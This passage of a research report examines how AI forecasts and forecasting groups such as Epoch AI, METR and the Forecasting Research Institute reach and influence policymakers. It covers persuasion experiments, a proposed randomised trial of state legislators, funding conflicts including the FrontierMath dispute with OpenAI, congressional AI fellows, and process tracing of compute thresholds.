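The median rose by 20 points, although 54 of the 89 respondents did not change their answer. Another 29 moved to a higher range and 6 moved to a lower one. Respondents chose from seven ranges, including 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers represented each range by its midpoint, so a few people crossing the 60% boundary were enough to raise the median by 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

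| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One person had heard nothing about the subject before. Newcomers changed their minds most, which makes sense if the arguments were new to them. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so people impressed by the talk might have remembered knowing very little beforehand, and this alone could produce part of the pattern. The result for experts comes from two people.

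Kestin and Soares calculate a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of a real upward shift. The ratio compares how probable the 35 changed answers would be if each had an 83% chance of moving up, the proportion observed, with how probable they would be if each were equally likely to move up or down. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation, but the ratio doesn't show what caused the shift, because neither calculation takes the event into account.

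The study had no control group, so the 6-point change may not all be due to the talk. Outside news is an unlikely cause because the two surveys were only about an hour apart, an advantage over the survey of local officials in 2022 and 2023. But people who answer the same question twice may feel that they ought to have learned something in between. They may also give the answer they think the speaker wants, even anonymously, and the speaker and the moderator were the study's two authors. If half the audience had been chosen at random to hear a talk on another subject first, their second answers would have shown how much of the change came from being asked again.

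The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The researchers acknowledge that people who chose to attend an event with that title differ from other people. They did not conduct a follow-up survey, so some of the change may have faded within a day.

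### Mayors who changed a policy

Researchers outside AI have traced the effect of information through to the adoption of a policy. The best example is *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), which reports two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities in Brazil.

In the first, 764 local officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores where they lived. They could then bid for the results of a real evaluation, using tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States. On average they bid the equivalent of about $36. After seeing a result, they moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it. For example, an official who expected an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations and read about a study that found 0.5 would move to roughly 0.3. About a quarter did not change their estimate.

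The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but the difference was smaller than statistics would justify. One study from Colombia had almost 11 times as many participants as one from Jamaica. Under simple assumptions, the odds-like measure of weight that Hjort and colleagues used should have been larger for the Colombian study by the same factor, but it was only 1.8 times as large. Officials who treat AI forecasts the same way would give too little extra weight to a doubling time based on many models, compared with an estimate for a single new model.

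The second experiment took place at a convention for newly elected mayors in late 2016. The researchers randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors in the study and invited them to a 45-minute session. A Brazilian instructor explained that letters reminding people to pay their taxes had increased payment in several trials, and handed out a short policy brief. The other 937 mayors were not invited. Fifteen to 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and asked whether they were sending reminders.

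Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, and they were younger and more likely to have a degree than those who stayed away. To avoid bias from these differences, Hjort and colleagues compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not, and attributed the whole difference between the two groups to the mayors who attended. They estimate that attending raised the chance of using reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 31.7%, which implies a difference of about 4 points across all invited mayors.

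The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% interval from just below zero to about 21 points. Other results make a real effect more likely. Mayors who attended had more accurate beliefs about the letters up to two years later, and so did tax officials in their municipalities, most of whom had presumably not attended. The information therefore seems to have passed from mayors to their staff, which is similar to how AI forecasts spread indirectly but involves fewer steps.

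Tax reminder letters were an easy test because they are inexpensive and uncontroversial, a mayor can introduce them without much help, and the session supplied a template. An AI forecast gives policymakers nothing similar to copy. Hjort and colleagues also cannot rule out that a recommendation without the evidence would have worked just as well. If so, the result is better evidence that advice influences policy than that research does, and it gives less reason to expect that forecasts without advice will have an effect.

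### Cities that ignored their own results

American city governments were less responsive, even to research they had helped carry out. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials that 30 cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that tests small changes to government communications. In a typical trial, the city sent some residents with unpaid traffic fines its usual letter and sent others a simpler one. Cities adopted the new version after 27% of the trials.

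The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the changes that had a positive and statistically significant effect, and 25% of those that had no benefit or did harm. Experts whom DellaVigna and colleagues surveyed had predicted that cities would adopt 47% of the significant ones. Whether a city had already been sending a similar letter or email before the trial mattered much more. Cities adopted 67% of the changes when they had, and 12% when the trial had created a new communication.

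DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia. A department that already sends a letter every month can easily change the wording, but a new letter needs someone to take responsibility for it. Of the 15 staff who mentioned their trial's result, 14 recalled it correctly, so forgetting was not the main problem. When the researchers asked city employees what would help them adopt successful ideas, higher priority from their leaders came near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

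The letter each resident received was chosen at random, but the cities with an existing letter were not, so the gap between 67% and 12% could partly reflect other differences. However, the gap also appears when the researchers compare trials within the same city. They also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found that the session had a larger effect on municipalities that were already sending some kind of reminder.

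If AI policy works the same way, a forecast will have the most influence where a government already produces a document that includes a relevant figure, such as an annual risk assessment. Officials can easily replace last year's figure with a better one. A forecast that implies a new agency or programme faces the same obstacle as the new letters, and even much better data might not help much.

### The experiment nobody has run

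No study found so far gives AI forecasts to randomly chosen officials and then observes their decisions, though each existing study has part of this design.

| Study | Who received the information | Was it a forecast about AI? | Did chance decide who received it? | What the researchers observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | State legislative offices | No, general information about AI | Yes | Clicks and webinar attendance |
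| Menon and Zhang | American adults | Yes | Yes | Opinions |
| Kestin and Soares | An audience at Harvard | Partly, an argument about future AI | No | Opinions an hour later |
| Camp and colleagues | State legislators | No | Yes | Cosponsorship and tweets |
| Hjort and colleagues | Brazilian mayors | No | Yes, through invitations | A policy in use up to two years later |
| DellaVigna and colleagues | American city departments | No | Not between cities | Adopted communications |

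Such a study is possible even in Congress. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes the RPC model, a programme that pairs researchers with congressional offices. In a pilot, ten offices made 79 requests for evidence about children and young people. A randomised trial then found that the programme affected how legislators used research in legislation. The outcome chosen for another trial, described in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023), was state legislators' use of research in public discourse. Neither trial was about AI, but a forecasting group could use the same method and outcome measures.

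The experiment sketched below would use state legislators, because there are thousands of them and they leave public records. Nonpartisan legislative staff, who did better than the advocate in the southern experiment, would give each legislator a 20-minute briefing on AI. The control group would hear what AI systems are and how the state government uses them. The forecast group would hear a shorter version of this, followed by a trend in AI capabilities, a forecast range for the next three years and the main reasons the forecast might be wrong. Neither version would mention a bill, which would keep the briefings within the limits that groups like Epoch AI set for themselves.

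The main outcome would be whether a legislator cosponsors a particular AI bill in the following session. Bill introductions would be too rare to use as the outcome. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) put the number of AI bills that year at about 1,000 out of nearly 250,000, or one for every seven state legislators. Before the session, the researchers would publish their rules for choosing the bills and for classifying each as restricting or promoting AI. They would need to analyse the two kinds separately. A forecast of rapid progress might lead one legislator to support safety tests and another to support subsidies for data centres, and a combined count could hide both effects.

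The number of legislators required depends on the share who would cosponsor without the forecast, *p*₀, and the share who would do so with it, *p*₁. By the usual statistical standards, it is approximately:

**Legislators per group = 7.84 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²**

The trials on veterans' bills suggest starting with 10% for *p*₀ and 15% for *p*₁. The formula then gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 legislators in each group. This number assumes every briefing takes place and nobody in the control group hears the forecast. The table relaxes both assumptions.

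| Situation | Difference between groups | Needed per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every legislator in the forecast group hears the forecast | 5 points | 680 | 1,360 |
| 86% hear it, the share the staffer managed to meet | 4.3 points | 900 | 1,800 |
| 86% hear it, and so do a quarter of the control group through colleagues | 3.05 points | 1,870 | 3,740 |
| 38% hear it, the share of invited mayors who attended in Brazil | 1.9 points | 4,230 | 8,460 |

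The last total is larger than the number of state legislators in the United States, which is about 7,300. An experiment that only invited people to a session would therefore almost certainly fail to detect an effect of this size. Briefing 2,000 legislators in their offices would work better than emailing all of them.

Even the first row may be optimistic, because the 5-point effect came from briefings about specific bills, and a forecast is less directly related to any bill. If hearing a forecast raised cosponsorship by only 2 points, the study would need about 7,700 legislators, which is again more than there are. A null result from a smaller experiment would rule out large effects but not small ones.

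It would also be hard to keep legislators from talking to each other. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes a private Signal group, "Frontier AI Legislators", in which Democratic lawmakers from different states share and adapt the wording of AI bills. One briefed member could pass a forecast to dozens of others within minutes. Giving all legislators in a state the same version of the briefing would stop different versions from mixing within a legislature, but members could still share them across states through this chat. It would also reduce statistical power, because members of the same legislature tend to act alike, so each additional member adds less information.

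The researchers could instead try to measure how much the forecast spreads from the forecast group to the control group. Half of the forecast group might hear that training compute grows fivefold a year, and the other half that it doubles about every five months. These nearly equivalent phrases are easy to tell apart in a speech or a bill's preamble. If legislators in the control group began using either phrase more often, that would suggest the forecast had reached them. A short survey a month after the briefings could ask everyone for their own estimate of AI progress, to see whether the forecast had changed beliefs even where it hadn't changed a vote.

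A forecasting organisation could start with a smaller experiment. When more offices ask for a briefing than its staff can visit, it could draw lots, visit the winners first and record what both groups do over the next year. With 40 offices in each group a year, one organisation would need 17 years to reach 680 in each group. Five organisations that gave the same briefing and measured the same outcome could together reach that number in less than four years.

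## Funding, briefings and commissioned work

The officials who hear from forecasters are not a random sample. Some pay for advice, some attend briefings, and some work beside a colleague paid by a foundation that also funds forecasting. These contacts may influence policy without producing a citation or a news story, but they leave other evidence in donor and client lists, submissions to governments and investigative reporting.

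### Epoch AI's donors and clients

Almost all of Epoch AI's donated money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, and the amounts it states add up to about $50 million between June 2022 and October 2026. Coefficient Giving gave about $48 million of this, or 96%. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

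Epoch AI's clients are more varied, although it does not publish what they pay. They include the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. The European AI Office and the British technology department have paid for consultations, and ARIA, a British government research funding agency, commissioned an analysis of AI chips. Epoch AI counted 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025. It lists its briefings to members of Congress, their staff and British officials separately, among its events and unpaid work.

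A paid consultation is better evidence of use than a visit to a website. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so an agency that hires it presumably expects the work to be useful. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, says the British department has come back several times and that the work was meant to inform its policy decisions. He does not name any of those decisions, and says Epoch AI cannot reveal details such as those of upcoming regulation.

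Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these stocks would gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most. Epoch AI could therefore profit if its forecasts made investors more optimistic about AI. It does not state the size of the holdings, so outsiders cannot tell how strong this incentive is.

Such conflicts matter because much of Epoch AI's influence depends on its reputation for neutrality. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI told Epoch AI that people in Washington policy circles trust it and do not suspect it of "motivated reasoning". A group that offers only data has more to lose than an advocacy group if its funders are found to have an interest in the outcome, because readers expect that of advocacy groups.

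### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI put this reputation at risk with FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics for AI models. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, and Epoch AI announced the test in November 2024. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, a record. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support, which the four earlier versions had not mentioned.

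A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, objected that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying, and noted that people had assumed no AI company could see the questions.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed most of this. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions, except those for a set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalising. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch AI told only some of them.

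Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. One of the mathematicians answered that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because it was unclear how anyone could check it. Others argued that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems, by testing many small experimental models on them and keeping whichever changes raised the score. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed that the o3 score was genuine, but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model itself on problems OpenAI had not seen.

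Officials can't easily use FrontierMath scores to compare AI companies, because OpenAI has seen most of the problems and its competitors have not. Sevilla acknowledged in June 2025 that this had reduced confidence in the results for OpenAI's models. Epoch AI promised to own its future benchmarks, offer AI companies equal access to them and name the funders when it releases them.

Epoch AI has kept OpenAI as a client. OpenAI paid for a harder set of FrontierMath problems and, in 2026, for an audit of the data. That June, Epoch AI released an update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The errors had no obvious connection with OpenAI's funding, so a reader who checked only for conflicts of interest would have missed them, yet they could have distorted the scores of every company's models.

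Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) republishes the scores with Epoch AI's disclosure that OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to part of it. This caveat has stayed with the results more often than many of those on METR's time horizons, probably because Our World in Data copies the description along with the numbers. A journalist who reports only a score may still leave it out.

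### A forecast with a Federal Reserve economist

Public bodies sometimes help produce forecasts. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026). The survey behind it covered 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's publication of the same title.

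Respondents first forecast the US economy as they expected it to develop. They then repeated the forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, using scenarios like those in the institute's monthly panel. Comparing the forecasts lets the researchers separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about economics. For example, if two economists both expect annual growth of 2.5%, one may doubt that AI will improve much, while the other may expect great improvement but think businesses will adopt it slowly.

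The median economist expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year. In the rapid scenario, to which economists gave an average probability of 14%, the median forecast rose to 3.5% a year by 2050. In that scenario, 55% of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with about 62% in a projection by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which supplies Congress with economic estimates.

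Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long run came mostly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from how fast they thought AI would improve. If they are right, better data on training compute or time horizons would resolve only the smaller part of the disagreement. That would limit how much capability forecasts can inform economic policy, even when officials read and believe them.

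The survey also asked about policies. It found that 72% of economists supported retraining workers, while 14% supported a guaranteed job for everyone, compared with 57% of the public. A legislator could cite these results as expert advice, although conducting a survey is not the same as recommending the policies its respondents support.

Calling this a forecast by the Federal Reserve would be misleading. Only one of the 15 authors, Ezra Karger, lists the Chicago Fed as an employer, while seven list the Forecasting Research Institute. The title page says that the paper's views are not necessarily the bank's. According to Karger's CV on the bank's website, Karger is also the institute's research director and a co-founder, and has advised Open Philanthropy since 2023. Open Philanthropy funded the study. The forecast probably reached the Fed's publication series because Karger works for both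 the bank and the institute, not because the bank sought a forecast.

The paper could also distort a citation count. It cites the institute's monthly expert panel, so a database that treats Fed working papers as policy documents could credit the institute with a citation from a central bank, even though the institute's staff helped to write the paper. Karger and colleagues also issued the study through the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, so the citation could be counted twice.

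The acknowledgements thank people at the CBO who attended a seminar on the project, so some of the officials who make the government's projections have heard the results. If the CBO later lowered its projection for 2050 and cited the study, that would be unusually clear evidence of instrumental use.

### From data to requests

Forecasts also reach officials through groups that want to influence their decisions. METR combines research with some policy advice, while the Center for AI Policy, in Washington, and ControlAI, which campaigns in Britain, are advocacy groups. The table lists their activities alongside Epoch AI's, from research at the top to lobbying, in the ordinary sense of the word, at the bottom.

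| Activity | Example | What it asks of officials |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing data | Epoch AI's database of AI models | Nothing |
| Advising a client | Epoch AI's consultations for the European AI Office | Nothing, as far as outsiders can tell |
| Answering a government's request for comments | METR's comment on the US AI Action Plan | Standards for testing, better security and preparation for stricter rules |
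| Using other people's forecasts to support a policy | The Center for AI Policy's articles | Safeguards, including national security audits |
| Meeting legislators with a request | ControlAI's briefings | Public support for a campaign to regulate AI |

METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), dated March 15, shows how easily one organisation can move along this scale. In it, METR told the government that the time horizon of AI systems had grown more than 100-fold in five years, from a few seconds to over half an hour, and that if the trend continued, they would handle month-long tasks within another five years. METR had not yet published the research, so officials could have read the result before journalists did.

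METR then recommended that the government lead work on formal standards for measuring dangerous abilities. It also suggested preparing rules that might later require companies to report large training runs and accept outside oversight. The government had asked for suggestions and no bill was involved, so the comment is closer to advice than to lobbying. But METR did ask for decisions, so any resemblance between its comment and the final plan would be evidence of direct influence. That evidence would be weak, because many other groups also sent comments.

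Within a week, the Center for AI Policy used METR's finding in *The Rapid Rise of Autonomous AI* (2025), which explains the measure accurately, including the 50% success rate that the New York Times later described imprecisely. It argues that AI able to handle tasks of four hours or more would pose greater security risks, and calls for "robust safeguards".

Two weeks later, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025) used *AI 2027* to argue for national security audits of the most advanced AI systems. The group had already recommended these audits in its comments on the AI Action Plan, so the scenario cannot have been the reason for the proposal. The article also says that the United States must act whether superintelligence arrives "in one year or ten". Citing the scenario was symbolic use, though it might still have helped the proposal by giving officials a reason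 to read about it that week.

The article says the scenario was written by a team of experts that includes a former OpenAI researcher. It does not mention that another member of the team, Thomas Larsen, founded the Center for AI Policy. A congressional aide could easily have taken the article for an independent endorsement.

ControlAI uses the most direct method, which is to brief lawmakers. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meetings with more than 70 members of the British Parliament and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland between late 2024 and May 2025. About 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots. One in three agreed to support a public statement that AI poses an extinction risk and that the most powerful systems need regulation.

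García Martínez points out that public support for a strongly worded statement is better evidence of an effect than a polite thank-you. But the legislators had chosen to accept a meeting, and there was no control group, so the result does not show how many would have signed after reading a letter. It also shows little about forecasts. García Martínez recommends leading with a warning signed by famous scientists and AI executives, followed by opinion polls and press articles. A legislator who sees a forecast in one of those articles may remember it as a campaigner's claim.

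### The AI fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows, who worked as temporary staff in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings in Fortune. The three senators leading work on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had such a fellow, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow came directly from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for staff in this way.

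Critics thought the fellows would draw Congress's attention towards distant catastrophes and away from present harms such as biased software. Politico's later article *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quotes an anonymous researcher who believed constant repetition had led people in Washington to assume the danger was real. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, said managers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed staff to describe problems as catastrophic to win more grants from Open Philanthropy.

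The center replied that its work on large biological threats long predated its first Open Philanthropy grant, in 2016, and that the funder had not paid it to work on existential risks. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said being concerned about catastrophe did not mean dismissing other research, and that many experts outside the organisation shared that concern. Samuel Hammond, an economist sympathetic to the movement, said its members were sincere and deserved credit for noticing AI early.

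Open Philanthropy had not hidden the programme, although Lazzaro called the influence covert. It advertised for applicants, and Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022) gives the cost of one year's group of fellows as $2,869,940. But somebody who met a fellow in a senator's office might not have known who paid the fellow's salary.

AI companies also helped pay for congressional fellows. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supplied about 35% of the money for six AI fellows in Senate offices. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which ran the programme, said that the companies had no say in choosing the fellows or their offices. The Horizon Institute, through which Open Philanthropy funded its congressional fellows, had also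 contributed $150,000 to the programme.

Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* now carries a notice that the programme has ended. By 2024, a campaign led by IBM and Meta was winning the argument against strict rules for advanced AI, according to Politico reporting quoted in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. Representative Ted Lieu, who had once called himself "freaked out" by such systems, now wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent. For the 2026 elections, a political fund backed by technology executives raised almost 50 times the cost of the 2022 fellowship ($140 million, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams).

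Accusations about philanthropic money have continued, sometimes with figures that are hard to interpret. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a claim that donors around Coefficient Giving have given more than $611 million, and calls the newspaper story containing it deceptive. The total combines donations to election candidates with grants to AI safety organisations, so it does not show how much the donors spent to influence AI policy.

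### Research on industry capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, offer a way to judge such accusations by defining regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition excludes harmful laws that industry did not bring about and successful lobbying for laws that benefit the public. Paying for a Senate fellow does not by itself meet either condition.

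Researchers interviewed 17 AI policy experts from universities, government and civil society about how industry influences policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which includes steering attention towards some problems and choosing how to measure them. Thirteen mentioned advocacy aimed at legislators, and ten mentioned "academic capture", in which companies influence researchers who then influence policymakers. These counts reflect the experts' concerns and don't measure how often each method works. The researchers interviewed nobody from industry.

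Academic capture is a form of indirect influence that starts with a company rather than a forecaster. For example, if governments judged AI progress by FrontierMath, a test that OpenAI commissioned and owned, OpenAI would have some influence over what they noticed. The dispute over FrontierMath produced no evidence that any policy had changed as a result, so it does not amount to capture. Research groups can also depend on companies for access to models, as well as for money. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have given METR access to their models and credits to use them, and METR would find it harder to do its work if they stopped.

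### One funder, many citations

Common funding makes influence harder to measure, even if everyone involved is honest. Coefficient Giving supports Epoch AI, paid for the study with the Chicago Fed economist, and gave the think tank RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity in 2023. It has also paid the salaries of people in government who read such research. Epoch AI's estimates help Coefficient Giving decide which AI projects to fund, so a forecast can affect who gets funding to repeat it.

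Suppose a foundation worried about rapid AI progress pays one group to produce forecasts and separately pays for a Senate fellow. A year later, the forecasts are well known and the fellow's senator is giving speeches about rapid progress. Because the foundation's worry led to both, they would appear connected even if the fellow had never read the forecasts. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder.

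Shared funding can also make support look broader than it is. If 20 organisations cite a forecast and each found it independently, that is 20 separate judgements that it was worth using. If they all took it from one funder's reading list, it is closer to one. Survey researchers have a formula for answers that tend to agree, which gives a rough idea of the difference:

**Effective number of sources = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)**

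Here *n* is the number of organisations and *r* is the correlation between their choices, which ranges from 0 if they choose independently to 1 if they always choose alike.

| Correlation between organisations | Effective number of sources out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1 |

Even a modest correlation removes most of the apparent support. Nobody knows the true correlation for AI policy, and a shared funder does not prove that it is high. Groups that share a funder may still disagree, and the views of groups with different funders may be correlated because they read the same newsletter. Causation can also run the other way, if a foundation funds groups because they already use good data.

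An investigator can reduce the problem by giving more weight to users outside the network, such as the Federal Reserve, which published a note on AI competition, and the International Energy Agency, which published a report. Neither body relies on AI philanthropy for its budget. An investigator can also check whether an office's citations change when a fellow leaves Congress, usually within a year or two. If the office began citing a forecaster when the fellow arrived and stopped when the fellow left, the citations probably depended on that person. If they continued, the office may have come to value the research itself. Similar offices without fellows would be needed for comparison, because interest in AI was rising everywhere.

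### Why governments rely on outside experts

A network that makes influence hard to measure may still be a reasonable way to supply expertise. García Martínez found that members of the British House of Commons typically have three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and that some members of the House of Lords have none. In 1995, the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on technical questions. AAAS has sent scientists to work in Congress and federal agencies for 50 years, and placed more than 270 in 2023. Although Wei and colleagues are concerned about capture, they consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable because companies have knowledge that regulators need.

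The alternative to an outside-funded expert may also be worse. Travis Moore, a former congressional aide, told Bordelon about struggling with a cybersecurity bill because nobody in Congress could answer technical questions about it. Moore asked a large technology company, felt deeply uncomfortable about it, and later founded TechCongress, a fellowship programme that no longer takes corporate money. Removing a foundation's fellow from an office like the one where Moore worked would not make the advice neutral, because the office might depend on a company's lobbyist instead.

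Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, pointed out that most people would object if large banks paid for staff on the Senate Banking Committee. Disclosure and independent selection reduce this problem, but the funder still decides which subjects get experts. Lieu noticed this effect in 2023, when few of the technology-funded groups that approached Congress about AI asked for rules on biased facial recognition.

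Both sides would prefer Congress to employ more experts of its own. Two-thirds of TechCongress fellows want to stay on when their fellowships end, according to Moore, but fewer than a third can.

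## Tracing one decision: computing-power thresholds in law

Research can reach a government through fellowships, shared funders and private briefings, so it is hard to tell which route mattered. An investigator can learn more by tracing a single decision backwards. In AI forecasting, the compute threshold is the obvious candidate. In October 2023, a US executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Six weeks later, EU negotiators agreed on a lower threshold of 10²⁵ for the AI Act. Epoch AI keeps the best-known public record of training compute, and people often say that its data informed the US threshold.

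### Process tracing and contribution analysis

In process tracing, an investigator first lists the steps that would connect the research to the decision, then looks for the evidence each step should have left. Evaluators at the World Bank describe this as asking what observable traces the actions and links in a case might have left. If a dataset shaped a rule, someone who worked on the rule must have learned of the data before the text was final, and may have mentioned it in a memo, an email or an early draft.

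Some evidence can only rule out a claim that a dataset influenced a rule. If the dataset first appeared after the rule, the claim is false, but appearing earlier doesn't show influence, since thousands of unrelated datasets did too. Political scientists call this a hoop test, because a claim must pass it to remain viable. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be very surprising unless the claim were true, such as a memo in which a drafter takes the threshold from the dataset. Not finding one barely weakens the claim, since most influence leaves no memo.

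John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, developed contribution analysis for programmes that can't be tested with an experiment. The evaluator sets out how the programme was expected to lead to the result, checks each link against the evidence, considers what else could have caused the result, and writes an account of the programme's contribution. The evaluator then looks for more evidence where the account is weakest and revises it. The analysis ends with a judgement on whether the programme was one of the causes, but doesn't estimate its share of the credit.

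Mayne and Barbara Befani later combined the two methods in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (2016). They tried the combination on a teaching programme meant to improve girls' school performance and judged it better than either method alone. *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2017) applies a similar approach to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. It gives evaluators explicit criteria for collecting evidence and stating their confidence, partly so that they don't find only what they hoped to find.

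Researchers have also used the approach to test a research organisation's claims about itself. In *Clearing the fog*, Befani, D'Errico and colleagues (2016) applied it to policy work in Uganda by the International Institute for Environment and Development, which published the study. The study argues that counterfactual analysis cannot account for all the factors behind a policy change, and that evaluators should instead establish whether a clearly defined process took place. This standard is easier to meet, but an investigator may show that a drafter had the dataset open and still not know whether the drafter would have written the same rule without it.

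### What a memo is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change an investigator's belief. In a hypothetical case, an investigator starts with a 30% belief that a dataset shaped a legal rule, then finds a drafting memo that cites the dataset. She thinks such a memo would turn up in 40% of cases where the dataset shaped the rule and in 2% of cases where it didn't. In 100 cases like this one, the dataset would have shaped the rule in 30, and 12 of those would have a memo. Of the other 70, an average of 1.4 would have one. Finding the memo should therefore raise her belief to 12 out of 13.4, or about 90%.

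Suppose that she finds no memo, only an official document that cites the dataset a year after the rule. She expects a citation like that in 80% of cases where the dataset mattered and 60% where it didn't, because officials often add references afterwards. That gives 24 of the 30 rules and 42 of the 70, so her belief rises only to 24 out of 66, or about 36%. In general:

**New belief = (*p* × *a*) / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)**

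Here *p* is the starting belief, *a* is the chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true, and *b* is the chance of finding it if the claim is false. The last column of the table shows what happens if she looks for the evidence and it isn't there.

| Evidence | Chance if the dataset shaped the rule | Chance if it did not | Belief if found | Belief if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting memo that cites the dataset | 40% | 2% | 90% | 21% |
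| Later official citation | 80% | 60% | 36% | 18% |

How much the memo raises the investigator's belief depends mostly on the 2%. If drafters cited the dataset in 10% of cases where it made no difference, perhaps to justify a number they had already chosen, the memo would raise her belief to only 63% instead of 90%. Doubling the 40% to 80% would raise it only from 90% to 94%. She should therefore put most of her effort into working out how the same evidence could have arisen without any influence.

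The lack of a published memo about the American threshold is hardly evidence against the claim, because such a memo might exist but not yet be public. The public cannot begin to request most of the Biden White House's papers until January 2030, five years after the administration ended, and some may stay closed for longer.

### Who believed in compute, and when

The claim that Epoch AI influenced compute thresholds could mean that it led governments to choose compute as the measure, gave them the specific number, or affects how they revise and enforce the rules. The evidence for each of these is very different.

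Epoch AI's research passes the hoop test on timing. The founders' paper on training compute, by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, came out in February 2022, 20 months before the executive order. It found that training compute had been doubling about every six months since around 2010.

But some of the people who later made American policy had made up their minds earlier. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, the former White House AI adviser says he became convinced between 2018 and 2020 that computing power was important. He says the strongest technical signal was probably a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic. Scaling laws are regular relationships between the computing power used to train a model and how well it performs. GPT-3 came out that May and seemed to confirm them, and that summer Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United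 States should worry less about data and more about computing power.

Buchanan gave this account in late 2025, when he was also advising Anthropic, which gave him some reason to recall its founders' paper favorably. But the *Foreign Affairs* article was written at the time, before Epoch AI existed. The administration also restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, a year before it set a threshold for models.

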